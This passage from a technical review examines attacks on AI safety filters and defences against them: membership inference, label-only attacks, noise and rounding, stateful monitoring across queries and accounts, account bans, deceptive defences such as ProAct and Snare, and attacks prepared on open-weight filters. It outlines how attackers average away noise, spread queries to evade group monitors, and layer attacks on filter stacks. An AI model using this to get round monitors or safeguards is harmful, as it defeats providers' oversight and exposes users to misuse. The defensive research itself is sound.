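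An attacker must already have a conversation's text to test whether it was in the training data, which limits the harm more than the medical example suggests. A hospital record may not name the disease, so membership reveals something new, but anyone holding a conversation about self-harm can already see the distress in it. Membership would also show that the conversation probably took place on a particular service and that the provider used it. That could confirm that a disputed or anonymous transcript is genuine, or show how the provider labelled a conversation whose meaning was unclear.

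The user, who has the text, could run the same test to check whether a provider trained on it. But with error rates like these, the result would be weak evidence in a complaint.

An attacker without the exact text would need a different method. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) studies whether the output of a text-generating model is enough to tell if the model was trained on any data about a given entity, rather than on one exact text. A filter that returns a label gives an attacker much less information than generated text does.

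### Attacks that see only a label

A filter that returns only "allowed" or "blocked" can still leak membership. The simplest attack names an example as a member if the model labels it correctly. Its accuracy, when half the candidates are members, is

½ + (accuracy on training data − accuracy on new data) / 2.

If a model is 95% accurate on its training data and 85% accurate on new data, an attacker can guess whether an example was in the training data with 55% accuracy. The gap between the model's two accuracies could be wider on hard examples, which a filter would often get wrong if it hadn't memorised the correct label. Hughes and colleagues did not test whether choosing examples near the filter's decision boundary would help an attacker who saw only its labels.

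In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) get more information from each example by altering it and checking when the label changes. Training examples tend to lie further from the decision boundary, so larger changes are needed to change their labels. For a linear filter, the distance to the boundary contains the same information as the probability. The researchers found that this distance was also a good substitute for the probability in neural networks.

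On the Texas hospital records, an attack that added random noise to each record and counted the changed labels was 80.3% accurate, using 10,000 queries. An attack that saw probabilities reached 84.0%, and the simple label attack reached 73.9%. On images, about 2,500 queries were enough to match the attack that saw probabilities, at a cost of roughly $0.25 per example.

These results show that hiding scores alone does not prevent leakage, but they probably overstate the danger to a safety filter. The models had small training sets and overfitted heavily, and half the candidates were members. *OSLO* (2024) reports that label-only attacks generally need many queries and find few members at low false-positive rates. A conversation is also harder to alter slightly than an image or a table of numbers.

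Research on generative language models is less encouraging for the attacker. In *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025), three earlier label-only attacks had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing, while attacks that used token probabilities largely did better. The label-only result may not carry over to a safety filter trained for several passes on a few thousand conversations, because the filter has more opportunity to memorise each one than a language model trained on an enormous collection of text.

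### Defences and their cost

Hughes and colleagues first asked whether a provider could remove the vulnerable conversations before training. They used embeddings from three models to compare the meanings of hard and ordinary examples, and looked for hard examples unusually far from their neighbours. They found no significant difference, so they had no way to filter the conversations by content. With so few hard examples, the test could have missed a modest difference.

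A provider could instead find hard examples the way the attacker does, by training a separate filter and seeing which examples it gets wrong. The researchers did not test removing those examples and retraining. Doing so might make the filter worse at the ambiguous cases it most needs to learn.

Their second defence adds random noise to the filter's raw scores before the filter converts them to probabilities. A setting called σ controls the amount of noise. At σ = 0.1 or below, the attack's AUROC fell by two to five percentage points, while the filter's accuracy fell by less than one. At σ = 0.5, the AUROC for the smallest Llama model fell from 0.87 to 0.70, still well above guessing, and the filter lost more accuracy than at the lower settings.

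Adding noise works only if the attacker can't average it away. If the filter adds fresh noise each time, an attacker can send the same conversation 50 times and average the raw numbers. This shrinks the typical error about sevenfold, so noise of σ = 0.5 protects little better than σ = 0.07 would against a single query. Hughes and colleagues did not test this attack. A provider could return the same noisy answer whenever it receives the same conversation, though an attacker might get round this by making trivial edits to the conversation.

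Noise that changes only the probabilities can also leave a model open to attacks that use only its labels. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested a defence called MemGuard, which distorts probabilities without changing any labels. On the hospital records, it cut the accuracy of the probability-based attack from 84.0% to 50.0%, no better than guessing, but the label-only attack stayed at 80.3%.

Changes to how the filter is trained can reduce the leak. Hughes and colleagues found that repeating training examples to make up for a shortage, as a provider might do with rare conversations about distress, increased the leak. Using each example twice raised the boundary AUROC by 0.11 on average, and using it four times raised it by 0.14. Adding paraphrases instead lowered it by 0.08 and 0.10, and still made the filter more accurate than training without extra copies. The filter could learn the general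 idea without seeing the same wording repeatedly.

Unlike these measures, differential privacy offers a formal guarantee. During training, the developer limits how far any one example can change the model and adds noise to each update. A parameter, ε, sets the strength of the protection, and lower values protect more. The basic form guarantees that an attack can find at most *e*^ε times the share of members that guessing would find at the same false-positive rate. At ε = 1 and a 5% false-positive rate, the limit is 13.6% of members. At ε = 100, the calculated limit is far above 100%, so the guarantee is meaningless.

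Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that image models trained from scratch with differential privacy needed an ε above 100 to stay about as accurate as models trained without it. Differential privacy reduced accuracy much less when they started from a model already trained on other data, and this combination gave the best balance they found between privacy and accuracy. A safety filter built on an existing language model also starts from a trained model, but Hughes and colleagues did not test differential privacy on theirs.

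### Does membership leakage help an attacker get past the filter?

Membership inference and evasion both involve inputs near the decision boundary, and methods for one can help with the other. Choquette-Choo and colleagues inferred membership from an image's distance to the boundary, which they measured with HopSkipJump, a method Chen and colleagues had designed to fool classifiers.

Hughes and colleagues do not show that knowing a conversation was in the training data helps an attacker evade the filter. The filter has probably learned that conversation's label. If the label is "unsafe", the filter is more likely to block the conversation than a similar one that was not in the training data, so it is a poor choice for evasion. The attacker could also use a single query to check whether the filter allows the conversation, which is much easier than inferring membership.

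The selection step might be more useful for evading the filter, because it finds harmful requests that an independent filter tends to classify as safe. If filters share mistakes, the target may allow some of these requests too, but the researchers did not measure how many it allowed. This would be an ordinary use of a surrogate and would not require knowing whose conversations were in the training data.

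Attackers might also exploit a memorised exception, though this is more speculative. If a filter has learned to allow one suspicious-looking request because its training data labelled that request safe, the filter might also allow harmful requests with similar wording. This depends on how far the exception extends beyond the original text, which the membership scores do not measure.

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), cited by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, examines how training a model to resist evasion can make it more vulnerable to membership inference. A provider that uses sensitive conversations to harden a filter would therefore need to test it again for leakage.

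## What can a defender hide, blur or watch for?

A provider can make it harder for attackers to learn from a filter's responses by revealing less, giving less exact scores, looking for patterns across many queries, or sending misleading answers. Monitoring across queries has stopped attacks that got past filters checking one request at a time, but attackers who adapted to it still succeeded. Revealing less and blurring scores mainly make an attack take more effort, and misleading answers can also deceive honest users. None of these defences works well for a filter that anyone can download.

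### Returning only a decision

The simplest defence is to reveal only whether a request was blocked. According to AISI, this stops most earlier automated attacks, because they relied on scores, written feedback or the model's internal numbers. AISI's own attack needed only the block decisions. Its queries to Anthropic's filter cost $330, but the attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. Withholding scores therefore keeps out less skilled attackers, at least until somebody publishes a working tool.

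A provider can also hide which safeguard blocked a request. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a guarded system from open models, with one filter for requests and another for answers. They then attacked its layers one at a time, using requests for help with catastrophic harm.

| Attack | Success | Computing time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional attack | 0% | not reported |
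| Layered attack that sees which layer blocked each query | 71% | 507 GPU-hours |
| Layered attack prepared on a stand-in system | 33% | 15 GPU-hours |

The gap between 71% and 33% is only a rough measure of what hiding achieves. The second layered attack used far less computing time, so an attacker who used more might do better. But the researchers chose its best candidates by testing them on the target's separate filters, which an attacker facing a sealed system couldn't do. The target also blocked 15% of harmless requests, far more than most services could accept.

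McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, for example by having the chat model write the refusal when a filter blocks a request. They also suggest running every check even after one has failed, so that the response time doesn't reveal which check failed. The provider then pays for computing on requests it refuses, and an honest developer can no longer tell whether a filter or the model caused a refusal.

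Withholding scores makes it harder for developers to tune a filter. In the invented example of ten requests, a developer with the scores can tell from one log what raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would do. A developer who sees only the decisions at 0.5 would have to send all ten requests again to find out. An outside auditor would have the same problem and couldn't calculate the AUROC of 0.84.

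A provider could reduce this drawback by delaying the scores. If developers received them in a daily report, a search that needed 100 rounds of scores would take 100 days, but the delay would matter little to somebody adjusting a threshold. Attackers would still see the decisions immediately, so the delay wouldn't stop an attack like AISI's.

### Rounding and noise

Rounding limits how much a score can reveal. A score rounded to one decimal place has 11 possible values, so it carries at most 3.5 bits. A score sorted into four levels carries at most 2 bits, and a yes or no carries at most 1 bit.

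An attacker can still tell from a rounded score that a change has helped. Suppose a request scores 0.93 and the filter blocks everything above 0.5. If the filter shows exact scores, the attacker sees every small improvement. If it rounds to one decimal place, the displayed score changes when the true one falls below 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, which gives the attacker four signs of progress before the request gets through. If it returns only a yes or no, the attacker sees no progress until the request gets through.

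Adding random noise hides small differences, but an attacker can remove fresh noise by repeating the query. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the average of *n* responses has a typical error (its standard error) of

σ / √*n*.

With σ at 0.1, 400 repeats reduce the error to 0.1/20, or 0.005. The next table applies this to an attacker comparing two wordings with true scores of 0.60 and 0.62, and assumes that the noise follows a bell curve.

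| Repeats of each wording | Standard error of each average | Chance of ranking the two correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 56% |
| 25 | 0.02 | 76% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 92% |
| 400 | 0.005 | 99.8% |

The queries in the last row would cost about 40 cents at the price per query that AISI paid to attack Anthropic's filter. Rounding the noisy scores to one decimal place would hardly help the defender, because the noise moves the scores across the rounding steps, so their average still settles near the true value.

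The provider can instead fix the noise for each input, for example by calculating it from the text and a secret key. Repeating the query then returns the same number, so 400 repeats are no better than one. As with noise that protects training data, an attacker can try to get round this by averaging the results for trivially edited versions of the text, since each version receives different noise.

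Giving similar inputs the same noise would stop an attacker from using trivial edits to average the noise away, but the shared noise would cancel out when the attacker compared two wordings. If both scores have 0.08 added, the difference between them is still exact, and the attacker can use it to tell which wording is better.

These calculations assume that the noise affects only the displayed score. If it also affects the decision, an attacker can resubmit a blocked request until it passes. With a threshold of 0.5 and σ at 0.1, a request with a true score of 0.7 gets through 2.3% of the time, so 100 attempts have a 90% chance of at least one success. The filter would also block a harmless request with a true score of 0.4 about 16% of the time. A filter can also blur its responses by declining to decide on some inputs, and Gaikwad shows that the best place to do so depends on whether the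 attacker already knows the boundary.

Adding noise to scores hampers audits less than it hampers investigations of individual requests. Averaged over 10,000 requests, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds an error of only 0.001, so a developer can still measure how scores shift over time. But a developer investigating one wrongly blocked request cannot tell from a displayed score of 0.55 whether the true score is 0.45 or 0.65.

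### Looking across queries

An attacker searching for a weakness usually sends many similar queries, which can reveal the search even if each query looks harmless. Defences that remember earlier queries are called stateful. Researchers first developed them for image classifiers, where an attacker makes small changes to a picture until the classifier gets it wrong.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed monitoring each account by measuring how close each new image was to the account's earlier ones. The method could not detect attacks prepared entirely offline. *Blacklight* (2020) criticised it for detecting only a small share of the queries in an attack, which left it vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts.

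Blacklight instead compares short digital fingerprints of images from all users. It cut the success rate of some leading attacks to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). The comparison works only while the system keeps a record of the earlier images. If that record were cleared once a day, an attacker could wait for each reset, but Blacklight's developers estimate that the fastest successful attack would then take about three years, as cited in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023).

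The same 2023 paper showed that an attack can get around this defence. Its attack first probed the detector to learn how different two queries had to be to avoid being flagged, then kept its own queries that far apart. These defences can also mistake ordinary use for an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are naturally almost identical.

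Text is harder to monitor than images because an attacker can reword a request freely, and many honest people send a chatbot nearly the same request. A stateful filter for text therefore has to compare requests by meaning and then classify each group of similar requests as harmful or not.

Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested a filter of this kind in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. One model judges each query alone. The system also embeds each query and groups it with similar earlier queries from any user. Once a group has five queries, a second model judges whether a sample of them, taken together, looks like an attack. If so, the system blocks every later query that falls into the group.

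The researchers ran AISI's attack and PAIR on 35 harmful requests. In both cases the attacker saw only whether each query was blocked.

| Filter and attack | AISI's attack succeeded | PAIR succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Filter judges each query alone | 77% | 80% |
| Filter also judges groups | 0% | 9% |
| Same filter, attack spreads its queries out | 97% | 100% |
| Same filter, attack fools the group judge | 100% | 100% |

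The second row supports AISI's advice to monitor across many queries. AISI argues that its attack may be very difficult to stop just by improving filters that look at one interaction at a time. The last two rows show that monitoring across queries can fail once attackers design their queries to evade it. Spreading the queries out still worked at least 89% of the time when the attacker had to guess how the filter measured similarity.

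The tests favour the attacker because the filter received only a stream of queries, without the account, payment or internet address information that a real provider can use to link them. Sabolić and colleagues also built their filters from general-purpose models instead of models trained for the task. They counted an attack as successful when the filter allowed the harmful request and did not check whether a chat model would have answered it, so the 100% figures measure only how often attacks got past the filter.

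Judging similar requests as a group added protection, but it also raised the share of honest requests blocked from 0.35% to 3.5%. An attacker could deliberately raise that share further. With 250 queries, about 0.1% of all traffic, the researchers got the filter to block groups that contained ordinary users' requests, which added another 5.2 percentage points.

### When the harm is spread across accounts

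Monitoring across accounts can also catch misuse that isn't visible in any single conversation. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack that splits a hacking task into small jobs that look like ordinary engineering, then gives them to separate agents. A standard monitor caught this attack a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks.

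Their own monitor gives each conversation a suspicion score and groups it with similar conversations from other accounts. Several moderately suspicious conversations in one group can trigger a closer look, even if none would do so alone. The monitor's results depended on how much honest traffic surrounded the attack.

| Honest conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Honest conversations refused |
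|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The advantage is modest, and both monitors did worse when attacks were rarer. On a large service, attacks would be much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. The researchers also counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it, so the attacker might already have completed much of the work. However, the cross-account monitor tended to step in earlier, and it added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

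Six people who knew fully how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that using different vocabulary or renaming files could split an attack across several groups, and that ambiguous conversations could stay in the monitor's memory and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design in response. To their surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack after switching accounts.

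Any such monitoring requires the provider to keep some record of what people ask, which reduces the privacy even of users who are never blocked.

### Do account bans help?

A provider that detects an attack can close the account. AISI's test accounts were exempt from closure, but AISI notes that repeated flags on a standard account would probably lead to a ban. The $330 bill therefore leaves out the cost of a steady supply of new accounts, which may be the largest cost of a real attack.

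To illustrate how this cost could grow, suppose an attack produces 300,000 flagged queries, a little under half of the 660,000 queries AISI sent to Anthropic's filter, and the provider closes each account after 100 flags. The attacker would need 3,000 accounts. If each cost a dollar to set up, they would cost about nine times as much as AISI's queries did.

Some groups can run that many accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three laboratories that copied Claude's abilities used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, eight times as many as in the illustration. They got access through resellers who spread traffic across large networks of accounts and replaced banned ones. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

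The comparison has limits. Requests meant to copy a model's abilities can look harmless individually, so the accounts sending them may have drawn far fewer flags than accounts used to attack a filter would. Anthropic also traced the campaigns through internet addresses, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. A provider that can link accounts this way can close many of them together without waiting for each to reach 100 flags.

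Lowering the limit forces an attacker to use more accounts but also risks banning more honest users. With bans after 10 flags, the attacker in the illustration would need 30,000 accounts. If a filter wrongly flags 0.35% of honest requests, an average user would collect 10 flags in about 2,900 requests, compared with about 29,000 for 100 flags. A security researcher whose normal work resembles an attack could reach either limit much sooner. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) proposes tests for defences that track each user's history, and notes that attackers may avoid these defences by rotating accounts, which most honest users won't do.

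Warnings can help both honest users and attackers. OpenAI says some versions of its products have shown the message "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". An honest user can respond by explaining the work or applying for verified access, while an attacker learns that the account has been flagged and can switch to another.

Account bans are already common. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million bans for all violations from January to June 2026, compared with the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. No AI Lockout, a campaign site that cites the company's data, says users filed 52,000 appeals in that earlier period and won 1,700 (about 3.3%). A year before, Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reported 36,000 appeals and 1,500 successes (about 4.2%).

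These figures don't show how many bans were mistaken. The appeals amounted to less than 4% of the bans in each period, and people with a good case may not have known how to make it. An attacker with thousands of disposable accounts has little reason to appeal, so a wrongful ban can harm an honest user much more than a correct one harms an attacker.

### Answers that mislead the attacker

An adaptive attack needs reliable feedback, so a defender can try to corrupt that feedback. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ProAct that does this. When the chat model refuses a request, ProAct replaces the refusal with text that looks like a successful jailbreak but contains nothing harmful, such as meaningless code. A separate model checks that the text is convincing. The attacker's automated judge then classifies the attack as successful,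 and the search stops.

Across six target models, ProAct lowered the average success rate of four attacks by 11 to 61 percentage points. It was weakest against X-Teaming, which works through long conversations and still succeeded on 52% to 78% of requests to Qwen 2.5 7B. ProAct worked better alongside a filter on answers. For GPT-4.1 mini, X-Teaming succeeded on 8% to 26% of requests with the filter alone, and on 2% or less with both.

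ProAct depends on the attacker trusting an automated judge. A person with relevant knowledge might recognise a fake at once, and an attacker who has heard of the method can check each result more carefully. Even then, an attacker with one real success among 200 fakes has to examine about 100 results on average to find it. ProAct also does nothing when the model fails to refuse, so it can't help with requests that the model doesn't recognise as harmful.

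Zhao and colleagues report no loss of usefulness, but they measured this on ordinary instructions, which models rarely refuse. When the model mistakes a legitimate request for a harmful one, the user would receive a plausible but deliberately worthless answer and might act on it. A false-positive rate of 0.35% would mean 3,500 such answers for every million legitimate requests. After a plain refusal, users at least know to look elsewhere. Fake successes could also mislead outside safety testers, who might report breaches that never happened or stop looking before they found a real one.

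A second approach builds the deception into the model. In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) defend against attacks that search for text to add to a harmful request. They choose 100 rare "trap" tokens and retrain part of the model so that the search drifts towards them. The search may then get stuck, or stop early because the model gives a harmless reply that isn't a refusal. If the search does find text that works, that text is likely to contain trap tokens, which the provider can detect.

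Average attack success fell from 53% to 1% across five attacks on three open models, but the 1% excludes jailbreaks that the provider could trace. The defended models still gave harmful answers in 124 of 1,500 attempts (8.3%). Tracing caught 109 of these, 91 of which came from a single attack. Across the other four attacks, it caught 18 of 33 jailbreaks (55%). A traced jailbreak is harmless only if the provider checks for trap tokens before releasing the answer.

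Snare misled AutoDAN especially well because AutoDAN counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a success. On the defended models, between 96% and 100% of its claimed successes were false. Attacks with a better test of success would be harder to mislead. Du and colleagues also gave another attack, GCG, the full list of trap tokens to avoid. It still never succeeded against Qwen, but its prompts contained almost no trap tokens, so a successful prompt would have been hard to trace.

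Snare is less risky for honest users than ProAct because it doesn't replace refusals with fake answers. On ordinary text, tracing wrongly flagged 0.23% of inputs for Qwen and Llama, but 4.95% for the older Vicuna model. Retraining changed most scores on general tests only slightly, but Vicuna's MMLU score fell from 55% to 50%. Two of the ordinary filters compared with Snare stopped about as many attacks, so Snare's main advantage is that it needs very little extra memory and adds almost no delay.

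Commercial providers have considered milder measures. Anthropic says it is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for copying the model without making the service worse for legitimate customers, but does not explain how. When OpenAI flags a request for cybersecurity risk, it sometimes sends the request to a different model. The company acknowledges in *Cyber Safety* that this sometimes happens to legitimate work.

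In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a contributor complained of false triggers and quoted a plan to notify users in all versions of OpenAI's Codex coding tool. OpenAI's later guidance says developers can check their request logs to see which model responded, and the command-line tool displays a notice. Such notices tell attackers they have been detected, but without them an honest programmer could mistake a weaker model's answer for the best the service can do.

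### Filters that anyone can download

Most of these defences depend on the provider controlling access to the filter. Someone who downloads an open-weight filter such as Llama Guard or ShieldGemma can read its exact scores, remove any noise and run as many queries as their hardware allows. The provider doesn't see those queries, so it can't detect an attack from their pattern, and there is no account to close. Retraining a model as in Snare changes the weights, but an attacker can use the original version if it is also public.

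An attacker could avoid much of the monitoring described above by preparing an attack on an open filter and then using it against a closed one. In the 33% result, McKenzie and colleagues prepared their attack on filters built from Qwen and used it against filters built from Gemma. It needed about 40 queries to the target for each harmful request, compared with the hundreds of thousands that AISI's attack took.

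How well an attack carries over from one filter to another depends on how similar the filters are. In the earlier test of self-evaluation, text tailored to a Vicuna judge almost always failed against GPT-4. In McKenzie and colleagues' test, the two systems used different models but had the same basic design, and both relied on written instructions instead of training for the task. One part of the attack worked only because the answer filter checked the answer only once it was complete. The researchers expect the attack to fail against a filter that checks an answer while the model is writing it.

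Open filters may also be easier to beat than the best closed ones. McKenzie and colleagues found that conventional attacks got past every ready-made open filter they tested. The open Gemma 2 model, given written instructions and a few examples, did better than ShieldGemma, a filter Google had trained from it. An attack that works on a weak filter may exploit a mistake that a stronger one doesn't make.

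To make attacks less likely to carry over, McKenzie and colleagues advise providers to train their filters on private data and not to release closely related ones, whether as downloads or through free moderation services. Withholding these filters makes things harder for people who run open models, who need good filters too, and for researchers who want to study how filters fail. The team also found weaknesses in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking their components separately. But the 33% result comes from a system the researchers built themselves, so it doesn't show how often an attack prepared on an open filter would get past a commercial one.
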